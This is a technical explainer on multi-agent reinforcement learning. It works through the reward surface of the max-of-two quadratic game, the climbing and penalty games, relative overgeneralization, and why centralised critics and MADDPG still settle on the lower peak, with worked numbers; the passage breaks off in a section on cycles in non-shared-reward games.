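# Why gradient learners settle on the lower peak of the max-of-two quadratic game, and which remedies have been tested

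## Shared-reward games and learning by gradient ascent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an *agent*, acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, so each agent's reward depends on what the others do. An agent's *policy* is its rule for picking actions, which can be a table of probabilities or one fixed choice.

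Cooperation is often hard even when agents share a goal completely and so have no reason to undercut one another. They can settle into a mediocre arrangement and stay there, as they usually do in the max-of-two quadratic game, one of the simplest settings where this happens. Explaining why takes a little game theory and optimisation.

### Games with one reward for everyone

In the simplest kind of game, every agent picks one action at the same moment, without seeing what the others pick, and then the game is over. The combination of their choices is the *joint action*. If every agent receives the same reward for each joint action, the game is a *common-reward game*, in the terminology of Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the field's main textbook. (Other writers say "common-payoff", "identical-interest" or "team" game.)

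A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint action, or a set of policies, from which no agent can gain by changing alone. For two agents with a shared reward R, the pair (a1\*, a2\*) is an equilibrium if R(a1, a2\*) ≤ R(a1\*, a2\*) for every action a1 of agent 1, and R(a1\*, a2) ≤ R(a1\*, a2\*) for every action a2 of agent 2. Two agents can therefore be at an equilibrium with a reward of 2 even though another joint action gives 10, provided that reaching it requires both agents to change their actions at once.

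*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) puts the same idea in terms of learning. At an equilibrium, one more step of improvement by any single agent changes nothing. Several learners improving their policies this way side by side can have many stopping points with different rewards, whereas a single learner has only one.

### Following a gradient

*Gradient ascent* searches for high points on a surface by repeatedly taking small steps uphill. Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which the surface rises fastest at that point. The method stops where the surface is flat, typically at a *local maximum*, a point higher than everything close to it. The *global maximum* is the highest point on the whole surface. Gradient ascent can't distinguish the two because it uses only the local slope. The peak it reaches depends on where it starts, and the set of starting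 points that lead to a given peak is that peak's *basin of attraction*.

For example, suppose two agents each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. Let agent 1 play A with probability α and agent 2 play A with probability β. The expected reward is then 10αβ + 10(1 − α)(1 − β), and its slope in α is 20β − 10. So agent 1 gains by playing A more often exactly when agent 2 plays A more than half the time, and the same holds with the roles swapped. If both agents follow their own slopes in very small steps, they both end on A when α + β starts above 1 and on B when it starts below 1, which divides the square of possible policies into two equal basins.

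If the reward for matching on B is cut from 10 to 2, the slope in α becomes 12β − 2, the tipping point falls from one half to one sixth, and the basin of the better outcome grows to 17/18 of the square. The higher peak has the larger basin in this game, so gradient ascent has no built-in bias toward the worse outcome. For the worse outcome to have the larger basin, the reward would need a different shape.

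When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or a force, an agent's policy can be a single number, which the agent adjusts up or down. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) describes methods of this kind as "local search in the joint-action space". Each agent controls only its own coordinate, but their combined adjustments move the joint action along a single path on the shared reward surface.

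### How agents learn in practice

In the two-action example, each agent knew the reward table and its partner's policy. Learning agents usually know neither, so they have to estimate the slope from the actions they try and the rewards they receive.

A *policy gradient* method directly changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward, so actions followed by high reward become more probable. Individual rewards are noisy, so many of these methods also train a *critic* to estimate the expected reward from a given state of the environment and a given action. The policy, called the "actor", then shifts toward the actions that the critic rates highly. Value-based methods such as Q-learning have no separate policy. They keep a running estimate of each action's value and usually choose the action with the highest estimate.

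Many algorithms also keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that they sample at random and reuse. This reduces the new data they need, but with several learners, old data become outdated as the others change. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a chess program that used to win with a weak opening. Its opponent has since learned to counter it, but the program keeps learning from the old wins in its buffer.

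The remaining choice is what information each agent has. *Independent learners* each run an ordinary single-agent algorithm on their own actions and rewards, and treat the other agents as part of an environment, which keeps changing as those agents learn. At the opposite extreme, one central controller picks the whole joint action, which turns the team into a single agent. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three agents with six actions each have 216 joint actions, and five have 7,776. The controller must also be able to communicate with every agent at all times.

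*Centralised training with decentralised execution* is the usual compromise. During training, the algorithm may use information from all the agents, often through a *centralised critic* that takes the joint action as input. After training, each agent acts on its own observations, without the critic.

In *A Regularized Opponent Model with Maximum Entropy Objective*, Tian, Wen and colleagues (2019) use "opponent" for any other agent, including a cooperative one. "Partner" is the better word where the agents cooperate, and a *partner model* is then an agent's learned prediction of what the other will do.

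### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced a three-action game that researchers still use to show how cooperating learners go wrong. Each cell gives the reward that both agents receive. The margins give each action's average reward against a partner who picks A, B or C with equal probability.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C | Agent 1's average |
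|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |
| **Agent 2's average** | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | |

The best joint action is (A, A), worth 11. But an independent learner sees only its own action and the reward, not the payoff table. Its estimate for A is therefore an average over its partner's actions, which are more or less random early in training. For agent 1, A averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or −6.33, while C averages 3.67. Agent 2's estimates also favor C, the safest action, so both agents drift toward (C, C).

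The agents leave (C, C) because it is not an equilibrium. While agent 1 plays C, agent 2 can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to B, and agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by switching to B as well. Claus and Boutilier observed this sequence in their Q-learning agents, which were almost certain to begin at (C, C), then passed through the pair worth 6 and stopped at (B, B). The later moves can be slow, because an agent with a long record of its partner playing C needs a lot of contrary evidence before it follows the partner to B, and its own experimentation declines in the meantime.

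The climb ends at (B, B). If either agent alone switches to A, the reward falls from 7 to −30, so both would have to switch simultaneously to reach 11. A modest shift toward A by one agent would not make A the other's best reply. If agent 2 splits its remaining plays evenly between B and C, it has to play A about 65 per cent of the time before agent 1 does best by playing A.

This failure is called *relative overgeneralization*. Agents prefer a worse equilibrium because its actions score better on average over the partner's possible actions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting choices as "individually rational but collectively suboptimal". The climbing game fits the definition slightly awkwardly, because action B has the worst average of the three for agent 1. C has the best average, and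 the agents get to B only by improving on C one at a time. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) accordingly calls (C, C) a "shadow equilibrium". Averaging learners reach it first, and the −30 payoffs then separate them from the best equilibrium.

Newer algorithms have the same problem. Albrecht and colleagues ran an actor-critic method on the climbing game, and it converged to (B, B). Its centralised critic estimated the value of the situation as a whole, not of each joint action. In *CURO* (2022), Shi and Liu found that both value-based and policy gradient methods can fail this way on larger cooperative tasks.

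### Shared interests and the choice between equilibria

When two agents share a reward, any change that helps one helps the other by the same amount, so they have nothing to bargain over and no reason to deceive each other. Each agent must still work out what to do, because the right action depends on its partner's action and neither agent can choose for both. Game theorists call this the problem of *equilibrium selection*.

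Payoff dominance and risk dominance favor different equilibria here. One equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* over another if it gives every agent more. An equilibrium is *risk-dominant*, roughly, if its actions are safer for an agent unsure of what its partner will do. The standard illustration is the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters get 4 each if both go for the stag and 2 each if both go for hares. If they split, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Stag is payoff-dominant, but hare is risk-dominant because it guarantees at least 2 and averages 2.5 against a partner who tosses a coin, where stag averages 2. As Albrecht and colleagues point out, each agent's shift toward hare during learning then makes stag a still worse choice for the other, which pushes the other toward hare too.

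The Stag Hunt is not a common-reward game, though, since the hunters' rewards differ when they choose different actions. If there are two actions, the reward is shared, and both kinds of mismatch give the same reward, the conflict can't arise. The average rewards for the two actions are (high + mismatch)/2 and (low + mismatch)/2, so the action that leads to the better equilibrium always has the higher average. A shared-reward game needs more than two actions for the reward for the best joint action to be in the same row as a heavy penalty.

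In the *penalty game*, also from Claus and Boutilier, each agent has three actions. The reward is 10 if both choose the first or both choose the third, 2 if both choose the second, and a negative penalty k if one chooses the first and the other the third. All other pairs give 0. Against a random partner, the first and third actions average (10 + k)/3 and the second averages 2/3, so the safe second action has the higher average when k is below −8. With a penalty of −100, the agents were virtually certain to converge to the outcome worth 2. With milder penalties, they sometimes found one of the outcomes worth 10, since a few lucky early matches could make the risky actions look good.

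Claus and Boutilier found that agents that see each other's actions do little better than independent learners. They tested *joint action learners*, which estimate a value for every cell of the table and keep a tally of what the partner has played. Such an agent may have an accurate estimate of the reward of 11 for (A, A), but it still chooses its action by weighting each cell by how likely the partner is to play that cell's action, judging from the tally. This gives much the same averages that independent learners use. Both kinds of learner provably converge to some equilibrium if they explore enough and let the exploration fade, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will be the best one.

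Garrido-Merchán makes the same distinction for current methods. A common-reward game is an ordinary single-agent problem when a central controller chooses the joint action. If the agents act separately, the best outcome is still well defined, but the agents have to coordinate on it. Centralised critics don't guarantee this, so they need an additional mechanism to steer the agents toward the better equilibrium.

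The max-of-two quadratic game poses the same problem with continuous actions. Two agents each choose a number, and both receive the larger of two quadratic functions. One function is broad and peaks at a reward of 0 when both agents play −5, and the other is narrow and peaks at 10 when both play 5. Because a joint action is a pair of numbers, the entire reward surface fits on one contour map, and plotting a learner's path on that map shows where the path turned toward the lower peak.

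## The reward surface worked out in numbers

In the standard version of the max-of-two quadratic game, the actions a1 and a2 lie between −10 and 10, and the shared reward is r = max(f1, f2), where

- f1 = 0.8 [−((a1 + 5)/3)² − ((a2 + 5)/3)²]
- f2 = 10 − (a1 − 5)² − (a2 − 5)²

The broad hill, f1, has the lower peak at (−5, −5), and the narrow hill, f2, has the higher peak at (5, 5). The division by 3 and the factor 0.8 make the broad hill much gentler. If one agent moves one unit away from the lower peak, the reward falls by 0.8/9, or about 0.09. The same move away from the higher peak lowers it by 1, which is 11.25 times as much.

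The numbers below come from this formula by algebra, not from any experiment. They give the size of each basin and the depth of the valley, and show which kinds of search can cross the valley.

### The formula in print

The best-known source for the game, *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*, contains a misprint. It places the top of the first hill at (x1, y1) and the top of the second at (x2, y2), then lists x1 = x2 = 5 and y1 = y2 = −5. Those values put both hills at (5, −5). The game would then have a single peak, worth 10, and every gradient would lead to it. The paper's text puts the suboptimal solution at (−5, −5), so the signs of x1 and y2 must be wrong.

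*Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2019) printed the consistent version given above, as did Tian and colleagues later that year. Both papers also give the action range as −10 to 10, whereas the 2018 paper says only that the actions are bounded. *Multi-agent Actor-Critic with Time Dynamical Opponent Model* (Tian, Kladny and colleagues, 2022) contains another error in the formula, labelling both hills f1, but this one is harmless.

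*Recursive Reasoning Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a rescaled version of the game, with actions between −1 and 1, peaks at (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and widths of 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying every action by ten gives the standard surface, so the rewards and the relative sizes of the basins are the same. But slopes in the rescaled version are ten times steeper and distances ten times shorter, so a gradient step at a given learning rate moves a hundred times as far relative to the landscape. Learning rates from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

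### Where the narrow hill is on top

The reward is whichever function is larger, so the first thing to find is the region where f2 exceeds f1. The condition is

10 − (a1 − 5)² − (a2 − 5)² + (4/45) [(a1 + 5)² + (a2 + 5)²] > 0,

because 0.8/9 equals 4/45. Multiplying out, dividing by 41/45 and completing the square gives

(a1 − 5.976)² + (a2 − 5.976)² < 32.39.

The narrow hill is higher than the broad one inside a disc centred on (5.98, 5.98) with a radius of about 5.69. The centre lies a little beyond the higher peak because the broad hill is lower on that side, so the narrow hill stays above it farther out. The disc extends past the edges of the square at a1 = 10 and a2 = 10, and its rim passes exactly through the corner (10, 10), where both functions equal −40, the lowest reward in the game. The part of the disc inside the square has an area of 83.3, which is 20.8 per cent of the square's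 area of 400.

Inside the disc, the gradient points straight at (5, 5). The disc is convex, so small uphill steps toward (5, 5) never leave it. Outside the disc, the gradient points straight at (−5, −5), and ascents end at the lower peak unless they start in one of two slivers at the edges of the square, which lie behind the disc as seen from (−5, −5). An ascent from a sliver enters the disc on its way to the lower peak and finishes on the higher one. The slivers cover about 0.1 per cent of the square, which brings the higher peak's basin to 20.9 per cent.

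*Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* says that the gradient points to the suboptimal solution over "almost all" of the joint-action space, but with actions between −10 and 10, the figure is nearer four fifths. The paper doesn't give its bounds, and wider ones would make the claim more accurate. If actions ran from −20 to 20, the disc would fit entirely inside the square and take up 6 per cent of it, leaving 94 per cent where the gradient points to the lower peak.

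A basin covering about a fifth of the starting points isn't unusual for a good equilibrium. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) measured basins in a version of the Stag Hunt by starting learners from every point of a 21 × 21 grid. An ordinary policy gradient reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0 per cent of the points. They stress that existing convergence theorems for policy gradients are local. The theorems establish that a learner starting close enough to a stable equilibrium will converge to it, but they don't establish which equilibrium a learner reaches from elsewhere.

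The max-of-two game illustrates this well, although its actions are continuous and the theorems concern games with finitely many actions. Both peaks are stable in the relevant sense because the gradient leads back to each peak from any nearby point. The largest circle in which this holds has a radius of 9.83 around the lower peak and 4.31 around the higher one.

A success rate of 21 per cent also assumes that starting points are spread evenly over the square. Both Wen and colleagues and Tian and colleagues describe agents that start at (0, 0), which is outside the disc. Plain gradient ascent on the true reward never succeeds from there.

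### Width, not height

The higher peak has the smaller basin because its hill is narrow. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization*, Panait, Wiegand and Luke (2004) studied a family of such surfaces with other coefficients. They list the height, width and position of the two hills as separate sources of difficulty, and they expect a wider hill to draw in more searches even when its peak is lower.

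Two changes to the formula show how much each property matters. The first gives the narrow hill the same shape as the broad one and leaves its peak at 10. The quadratic terms then cancel, so the boundary between the basins becomes the straight line a1 + a2 = −5.6. The higher peak's basin grows from 21 to 74 per cent of the square, and the starting point (0, 0) now lies well inside it.

Another option is to raise the narrow hill's peak without changing its shape. At (0, 0), the broad hill's value is −4.44 and the narrow hill's is its peak height minus 50. The narrow peak would therefore have to be higher than 45.6 for agents starting at (0, 0) to climb towards it. Raising it fourfold, from 10 to 40, would still leave them moving away from it.

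### The valley

The higher peak lies inside the disc and the lower peak outside, so every continuous path between them must cross the rim. On the rim the two functions are equal, and the reward is 10 minus the squared distance from (5, 5). The best place to cross is therefore the point closest to (5, 5), which is (1.95, 1.95). The reward there is 10 − 2 × 3.05², or about −8.6.

On any gradual route from the lower peak to the higher one, the two agents' reward falls by at least 8.6 before it starts to rise. If they start from (0, 0), where the reward is −4.44, it still has to fall by about 4.1.

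The valley floor between the two peaks is a sharp crease, and a learner approaching from the lower peak gets no sign from the slope that a higher peak lies beyond it. The slope back toward the lower peak gets steeper with distance, from −0.89 for each agent at (0, 0) to −1.24 just before the crease, whereas on a smooth surface it would flatten out near the valley floor. Immediately past the crease, the slope is +6.10. Two learners starting at (1.9, 1.9) therefore finish on the lower peak, while two starting at (2, 2) finish on the higher one.

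The table gives both functions at the joint actions that matter most. Each slope is the rate at which the reward changes when one agent raises its action and the other agent's action stays fixed.

| Joint action | f1 | f2 | Reward | Slope for agent 1 | Slope for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−5, −5), lower peak | 0 | −190 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0), usual start | −4.44 | −40 | −4.44 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
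| (1.95, 1.95), lowest pass | −8.59 | −8.59 | −8.59 | jumps from −1.24 to 6.10 | jumps from −1.24 to 6.10 |
| (3, 3) | −11.38 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| (5, 5), higher peak | −17.78 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, −5), mismatch | −8.89 | −90 | −8.89 | −1.78 | 0 |

### Gradient ascent from three starting points

Suppose each agent knows the true slope of the reward in its own action, and both agents simultaneously move by 0.1 times their own slopes. Each step then closes 1.8 per cent of the remaining distance to −5 on the broad hill, and 20 per cent of the remaining distance to 5 on the narrow hill. If the agents start on the diagonal, they always play the same number, so one column per start is enough to show their actions.

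| Steps | Each action, from (0, 0) | Reward | Each action, from (3, 3) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.44 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.09 | −4.29 | 3.4 | 4.88 |
| 10 | −0.82 | −3.10 | 4.79 | 9.91 |
| 50 | −2.96 | −0.74 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 100 | −4.17 | −0.12 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

Agents that start at (3, 3) come within 0.1 of the higher peak in 14 steps, while agents that start at (0, 0) take 219 steps to come equally close to the lower one. The reward rises at every step of that longer run, so a plot of reward against time looks like successful learning to anyone who doesn't know that a reward of 10 was available.

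At the third start, (5, −5), agent 1 is playing its half of the best joint action and agent 2 is playing its half of the worse one. The gradient moves agent 1 away from its correct action and leaves agent 2 in place. The broad hill gives the higher reward here (−8.89 against −90 for the other hill), and it rises toward −5 in both coordinates. Agent 2 is already at −5, so its slope is 0. Agent 1's slope is −1.78, and its first step takes it from 5 to 4.82. After 39 steps it has passed 0, and the pair ends on the lower peak.

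Holding agent 1 at 5 leads agent 2 to 5 only if agent 2 starts above 0.37, where the narrow hill is the higher of the two and so sets the reward. From any lower start, including 0, which is just below the threshold, agent 2 moves to −5.

In practice, learners estimate the gradient and add noise to their actions, so they can cross a boundary that the exact gradient never crosses. From (0, 0), the nearest point of the disc is 2.76 units away, and to reach it both agents must increase their actions by 1.95 at the same time.

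### Exact best replies

Replacing small gradient steps with a search over an agent's entire range of actions helps at some points, but not at (0, 0). An agent that searches this way can jump straight to its best action without crossing a valley.

Fix the partner's action at y. The agent's own action enters each hill as a separate square, so −5 is always its best action on the broad hill and 5 is always its best action on the narrow one, whatever y is. That leaves two candidates to compare:

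- playing −5 on the broad hill gives −(4/45)(y + 5)²
- playing 5 on the narrow hill gives 10 − (y − 5)²

The two rewards are equal at y = 1.32 (to two decimals) and again at 10.63, which is out of range. The best reply is therefore 5 if the partner plays above about 1.32, and −5 otherwise.

Both peaks are Nash equilibria, and they are the only ones in which the agents play fixed actions. The best reply to −5 is −5, and the best reply to 5 is 5. If one agent switches alone to 5 at the lower peak, the reward falls from 0 to −8.89. Similarly, at (B, B) in the climbing game, switching alone to the better action lowers the reward by 37.

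When its partner plays 0, an agent gets a reward of −2.22 for playing −5 and −11.1 for playing 5. *Recursive Reasoning Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes the same preference on its smaller scale, where agents that start near (0, 0) rate −0.5 above 0.5. If both agents at (0, 0) switch straight to their best replies, they reach the lower peak in one round, whereas gradient ascent took more than two hundred steps.

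An agent whose partner plays 0 can't detect the narrow hill. The disc begins at 0.28 in each coordinate, so the line a2 = 0 misses it. If agent 1 sweeps through all its actions from −10 to 10, it finds a single smooth hill with its top at −5. If the partner plays between 0.28 and 1.32, a sweep reveals part of the narrow hill, but the best point there still gives a lower reward than −5 does. An agent can't fix this from this start by exploring its own actions more thoroughly, because the missing information lies in joint actions that neither agent can produce alone.

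Away from (0, 0), exact best replies do better than gradient ascent. At (1.5, 1.5), the gradient leads both agents down to −5. But each agent's best reply there is to jump to 5, because 1.5 is above the threshold of 1.32, and if both do so, they reach the higher peak at once. If the agents take turns, the outcome depends only on the starting action of the agent that moves second. With evenly spread starting points, that action is above 1.32 in 43 per cent of cases, so alternating best replies succeed about twice as often as gradient ascent.

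Simultaneous replies are less useful. If one agent starts above the threshold and the other below, each moves to the best reply to its partner's previous action. They land on (5, −5) or (−5, 5) and swap actions every round after that. This happens from 49 per cent of starting points in the square. Another 32 per cent lead to the lower peak and 19 per cent to the higher.

### What the actions in between do

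If the agents could play only −5 or 5, the game would be a two-by-two table with a reward of 10 if both play 5, 0 if both play −5 and −8.89 if they differ. An agent would gain by playing 5 more often when its partner plays 5 more than 32 per cent of the time. If each agent adjusts its probability of playing 5 in small gradient steps, the pair ends on the higher peak from about 80 per cent of starting policies, so the better outcome has the larger basin, as in the earlier two-action game.

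With the full range of actions, the share is 21 per cent. The rewards at the peaks and at the mismatches haven't changed, so the in-between actions must account for the reversal. They let the agents adjust in small steps, and across most of the square those steps lead toward the lower peak. An agent at 0 that had to choose between the two extremes would sometimes play 5 at the same time as its partner and receive 10. If it can play −0.09 instead, it takes that small, certain improvement.

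### Drawing both actions at random

The same surface is easy for a search that varies both actions together. Suppose a single searcher draws joint actions uniformly at random from the whole square, runs gradient ascent from each, and keeps the best result. Each draw lands in the disc with probability 0.208, so the chance that at least one of ten draws does is 1 − 0.792¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

The ascent after each draw matters because the reward at the drawn point doesn't reliably show which basin the point is in. The joint action (9, 9) is in the higher peak's basin but has a reward of −22, far less than (0, 0) in the lower peak's basin. A searcher that only samples therefore needs to draw a reward above 0, the maximum at the lower peak. Such rewards occur only within 3.16 units of (5, 5), an area covering 7.9 per cent of the square, so the searcher needs 29 draws for a 90 per cent chance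 of seeing one. It could also try all 441 pairs of whole numbers, which include (5, 5) itself.

This is the central controller's single-agent problem that Garrido-Merchán describes, and in this game it is small. The max-of-two game is hard for learners that improve locally or one at a time, and an algorithm that solves it may only have searched widely over pairs of actions.

That advantage shrinks as the team grows. If each extra agent adds a squared term to both hills, the reward is positive for 7.9 per cent of joint actions with two agents, 1.7 per cent with three and 0.05 per cent with five.

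With two agents, even independent learners sample joint actions evenly if both explore at random over their whole range. About one try in thirteen then brings a positive reward, so their experience includes evidence of the higher peak from early on. But an independent learner averages the few good outcomes of action 5 with the many bad ones.

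## What theory says about the gradients agents follow

The formula for the multi-agent policy gradient contains the same average. Take two agents with random policies, where π1(a1) is the probability density with which agent 1 plays a1, and π2(a2) likewise for agent 2. In a one-step game, their expected reward is

J = ∫∫ π1(a1) π2(a2) r(a1, a2) da2 da1.

Agent 1 controls only θ1, the parameters of its own policy, so π1 is the only factor that changes with θ1. Differentiating gives

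∇J = ∫ ∇π1(a1) Q̄1(a1) da1, with Q̄1(a1) = ∫ π2(a2) r(a1, a2) da2.

The update makes actions with a high Q̄1 more probable, where Q̄1(a1) is the reward for a1 averaged over the partner's current policy. The reward for the best joint action therefore contributes to Q̄1 only in proportion to how often the partner plays its part of that action.

Proposition 1 of *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* extends this to any number of agents and steps. The joint value Q, the expected total reward after a joint action in a given state, replaces r, and an outer integral weights each state by how often the agents visit it. In the proof, differentiating the value of a state gives the expression above plus the discounted gradient of the next state's value. Repeatedly expanding that gradient in the same way gives the state weights. Policies and values must be continuous so that derivatives and integrals can be swapped.

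The paper finds two problems with this gradient. First, Q is calculated as if the partners will keep to their current policies, which may be poor replies. This can't matter in the max-of-two game, because the game ends after one joint action and Q is simply r. Second, an independent learner has access only to the average Q̄1, which may give the wrong ranking of the actions.

### Critics that take both actions as input

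A critic that takes the joint action as input can store the reward of every pair separately, but this doesn't solve the second problem. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the expected gradient is the same as with an individual critic. If both kinds of critic are accurate, an individual critic's value for an action equals the joint critic's values averaged over the partner's behaviour. The individual critic does this averaging while it learns, whereas with a joint critic it happens when the agent updates its policy on joint actions that include the partner's random choices.

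In the climbing game, an agent with a joint critic therefore still favours C at first, as an independent learner does, even though the critic has the correct value of 11 for (A, A). Over 50 runs per method, agents with either kind of critic ended at (C, C), while a central controller always found (A, A). (C, C) is not an equilibrium, so exact gradient ascent would eventually leave it. The runs may have stayed there because policy gradients become very small once a policy is nearly deterministic.

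Each update is also at least as noisy with a joint critic as with an individual one. In the paper's breakfast game, cereal with milk is worth 3 and cereal with vodka is worth 0. If the partner picks its drink by tossing a coin, an individual critic always values cereal at 1.5, while a joint critic values it at 3 or 0 depending on the toss.

These theorems concern critics that track the agents' current policies. In MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, 2017), a centralised critic instead learns from a replay buffer. Each agent has a deterministic policy, which in a one-step game is a single number. To update agent 1, the algorithm draws past partner actions a2 from the buffer, calculates how the critic's estimate Q(a1, a2) would change if agent 1 shifted its current action slightly, and averages the results.

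*Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* grants that MADDPG deals with both problems above, since its critic can learn the best achievable values from old data and takes the joint action as input. But it objects that the partner's actions are drawn from the replay buffer rather than from the partner's optimal policy. It calls the resulting update "another way of averaging the Q-values", which would leave MADDPG still prone to relative overgeneralization.

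The first half of this argument is right because the average of the slopes is the slope of the average, so MADDPG moves each agent uphill on its reward averaged over the buffer. Whether a worse action can have a higher average reward depends on the game. The paper supports this second half with a sketch of two hills, not a calculation for the max-of-two game.

### The averages in the max-of-two game

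Suppose the partner's recorded actions are spread evenly from −10 to 10, as they would be after a period of purely random play. On the broad hill alone, agent 1's average reward is

−(4/45)(a1 + 5)² − 5.19,

where 5.19 is the average cost of the partner's distance from −5. Action −5 therefore averages −5.19. Playing 5 costs a further 8.89 on the broad hill, but it earns back 10.13 on average, because the narrow hill is the higher one whenever the partner plays above 0.37. Action 5 averages −3.95. The best action of all is about 4.1, which averages −3.53.

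If the partner picks actions uniformly at random, the higher peak's side therefore looks better, which is the opposite of relative overgeneralization. This result depends on the range of the partner's actions, as the table shows.

| Partner's actions spread evenly over | Average for −5 | Average for 5 | Best action above 0 | Its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to 5 | −2.96 | −3.91 | 4.0 | −3.43 |
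| −10 to 10 | −5.19 | −3.95 | 4.1 | −3.53 |
| −20 to 20 | −14.07 | −17.61 | 2.8 | −16.28 |

A partner that stays between −5 and 5 plays above 0.37 almost as often as one that ranges from −10 to 10, but it never plays above 5, where much of agent 1's gain from the narrow hill lies. The average gain from playing 5 falls from 10.13 to 7.94, which is less than the loss of 8.89. A partner that ranges from −20 to 20 usually plays too low or too high for the narrow hill. Action −5 has the best average in both cases. As a range centred on 0 widens beyond the standard −10 to 10, −5 becomes the best action again once the range extends past about 12.8 on each side. The 2018 diagnosis could therefore hold for a game with wide action bounds, but it doesn't hold for random play in the standard version.

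Agents that start at 0 still go to the lower peak in the standard version, because a gradient learner uses only the slope at its current action and doesn't compare the averages at −5 and 4.1. The averaged curve falls from the lower peak at −5 to a low point at about 0.36, then climbs to the higher peak near 4.1. An agent at 0 is just to the left of the low point, where the slope is −0.89, so it moves toward −5.

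Averaging over the partner's past actions does not change that slope. When an agent is at 0, the broad hill is higher than the narrow one whatever the partner's action, so the slope is −0.89 for every partner action in the buffer and for any mixture of them. Replacing the buffer's actions with the partner's optimal action, 5, would not help either, because at (0, 5) the broad hill is still higher (−11.1 against −15) and agent 1 still moves toward −5. The starting point and the local search therefore explain MADDPG's failure from this start better than the averaging does.

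The low point is so close to 0 that randomness in the agent's own actions can change the direction of its gradient. Suppose agent 1 draws its actions from a bell curve centred on 0 while its partner still chooses evenly from the full range. Agent 1's policy gradient then averages the slope over the actions it draws. The average slope is about −0.06 with a standard deviation of 1 and rises to about 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1.5, which moves agent 1 toward the higher peak. But if both agents draw from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, fewer than 4 per cent of their joint actions land on the narrow hill, and the slope stays below −0.5.

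The partner also doesn't stay evenly random. A partner that starts at 0 soon moves toward −5, and the buffer fills with its newer actions. Once about 19 per cent of the stored actions are at −5 and the rest are still evenly spread, −5 becomes the best action on average as well. Relative overgeneralization can then keep the agents at the lower peak, although it didn't cause their initial move toward it.

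More accurate gradient estimates wouldn't help from (0, 0), because the exact gradient already points to the lower peak. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) presents a method that reduces the errors that come from sampling too few joint actions, which can help only where the true gradient leads toward the best outcome. In most of the games considered, the expected gradient at the start pointed away from that outcome, because the agents were so unlikely to all cooperate at once. The researchers therefore changed some of the rewards before testing, for instance raising the best outcome in several two-action games from 4 to 5 for each agent.

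### Two learners and one controller

When two agents share a reward r and update simultaneously using exact slopes, they behave like a single learner doing ordinary gradient ascent on r. Agent 1 adds η ∂r/∂a1 to its action, and agent 2 adds η ∂r/∂a2 to its own, where η is the step size. The two slopes are the components of ∇r, so the joint action moves by η∇r.

A central controller that adjusted both numbers by the same rule would therefore take the same steps and, starting from (0, 0), also finish at (−5, −5). If the agents communicated or were merged into one, they would still end at the lower peak unless they also searched differently.

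If the agents used unequal step sizes, their updates would no longer match plain gradient ascent exactly, but the outcome from (0, 0) would be the same. On the broad hill, each agent's slope depends only on its own action, so both actions would still fall toward −5, one faster than the other.

In a *potential game*, a single function, the potential, supplies every agent's slope. A common-reward game is the simplest case, with the reward as its potential. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, prove that from almost every starting point in such a game, gradient learners with small enough steps end at a local optimum of the potential if they settle at all. They can't cycle or behave chaotically. The result assumes smooth rewards. The max-of-two game's reward isn't smooth along the crease between its hills, but a path from (0, 0) never meets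 the crease.

The same paper shows that gradient learners avoid some Nash equilibria, including some with poor coordination. Suppose two agents share the reward −x²/2 − 2xy − y²/2, where x and y are their actions. At (0, 0), neither agent can gain by moving alone, but if one moves to 0.1 and the other to −0.1, the reward rises from 0 to 0.01. Gradient learners that start slightly off (0, 0) move away in this direction. At the lower peak of the max-of-two game, however, every small joint move lowers the reward. To improve, the agents would have to make a large joint move, and the gradient gives no information about large moves.

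### Cycles and false equilibria when rewards differ

Learners with different rewards can fail in ways that are impossible in a common-reward game. The simplest example is a game in which agent 1 chooses x to minimize xy, while agent 2 chooses y to minimize −xy. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). If both agents follow gradient descent on their own losses in infinitely small steps, they circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. With a step size of 0.1, every step increases the squared distance by 1 per cent, so the agents spiral outward and double their distance in about 140 steps.

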